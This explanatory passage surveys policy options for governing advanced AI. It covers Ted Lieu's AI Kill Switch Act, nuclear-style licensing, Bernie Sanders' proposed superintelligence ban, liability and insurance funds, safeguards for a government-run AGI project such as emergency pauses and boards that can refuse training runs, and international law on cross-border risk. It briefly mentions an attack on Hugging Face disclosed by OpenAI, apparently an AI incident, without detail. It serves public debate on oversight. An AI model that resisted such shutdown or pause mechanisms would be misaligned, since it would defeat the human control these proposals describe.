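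In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, which is about 11% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

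A licensing system would instead require a company to get permission before it acted. The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress require a licence before any leading AI developer can sell shares to the public. It cites the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to private companies only under federal licence. A licensing authority could set a risk limit, as nuclear regulators do. But it would depend on the companies for much of its knowledge, and a large incumbent might welcome requirements that smaller rivals could not afford.

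Senator Bernie Sanders wants a federal AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people at most tasks or could threaten humanity. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI work until the rules were ready. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to define when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. Sanders intends to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, although Trump has opposed measures that could slow the industry.

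Holding AI companies liable for harm doesn't require anyone to predict which model is dangerous. In Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology compares liability to the pressure that led carmakers to fit seat belts and airbags. Liability can work when the company survives the harm and can pay for it. For larger harms, Congress would have to require insurance or a common fund, as it did for nuclear power in 1957. That fund now makes about $16 billion available, which would cover less of the damage from a global pandemic than from a serious reactor accident.

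A government-owned AI project would have no shareholders, but the government would still have a stake in its success. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes safeguards for a project in which the American government takes direct control of the most advanced AI development. Congress would give a board of technical experts the authority to refuse new training runs. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, and both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Without such safeguards, the project could resemble the Trinity nuclear test, where the government that wanted the bomb also controlled the test.

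Citizens' panels are better suited to judging what risk is worth taking than to checking technical claims. They can also include people from many countries. In September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed the same questions about climate policy in a project led by the Danish Board of Technology. Their recommendations were not binding. A regulator could give such a panel more influence by asking it to propose a risk limit and publicly explaining any decision to set a different one.

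When a decision about a risk can wait a few months, combining licensing with evaluators inside the companies fills the most gaps, because the evaluators supply information and the licensing authority has the power to act on it. One government would still make the decision.

### May one country decide for the rest?

Americans are about 4% of humanity. If their government approved a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 80 million, nearly 77 million of them in other countries. An elected government has more authority over its own citizens than a company does, but people in other countries did not elect it.

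International law gives limited protection to people endangered by activities in another country. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in the United States, and said that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm, which expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disaster. Under these articles, a state should assess the risk, notify the countries in danger and consult them. If the countries cannot agree, the state may still authorise the activity after taking the others' interests into account.

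A veto for every country would protect the others better, but any of more than 190 governments could then block a technology for reasons unrelated to safety. The states with advanced AI could instead agree on a common limit and let other countries help set it. According to the Common Dreams article, inspectors could verify compliance with such a treaty because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and the largest training runs need huge data centres. After his summit with Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

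Countries without leading AI companies can still have leverage over AI developers. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Either could refuse to supply a developer that exceeded an agreed limit, though it would risk retaliation from a much larger country.
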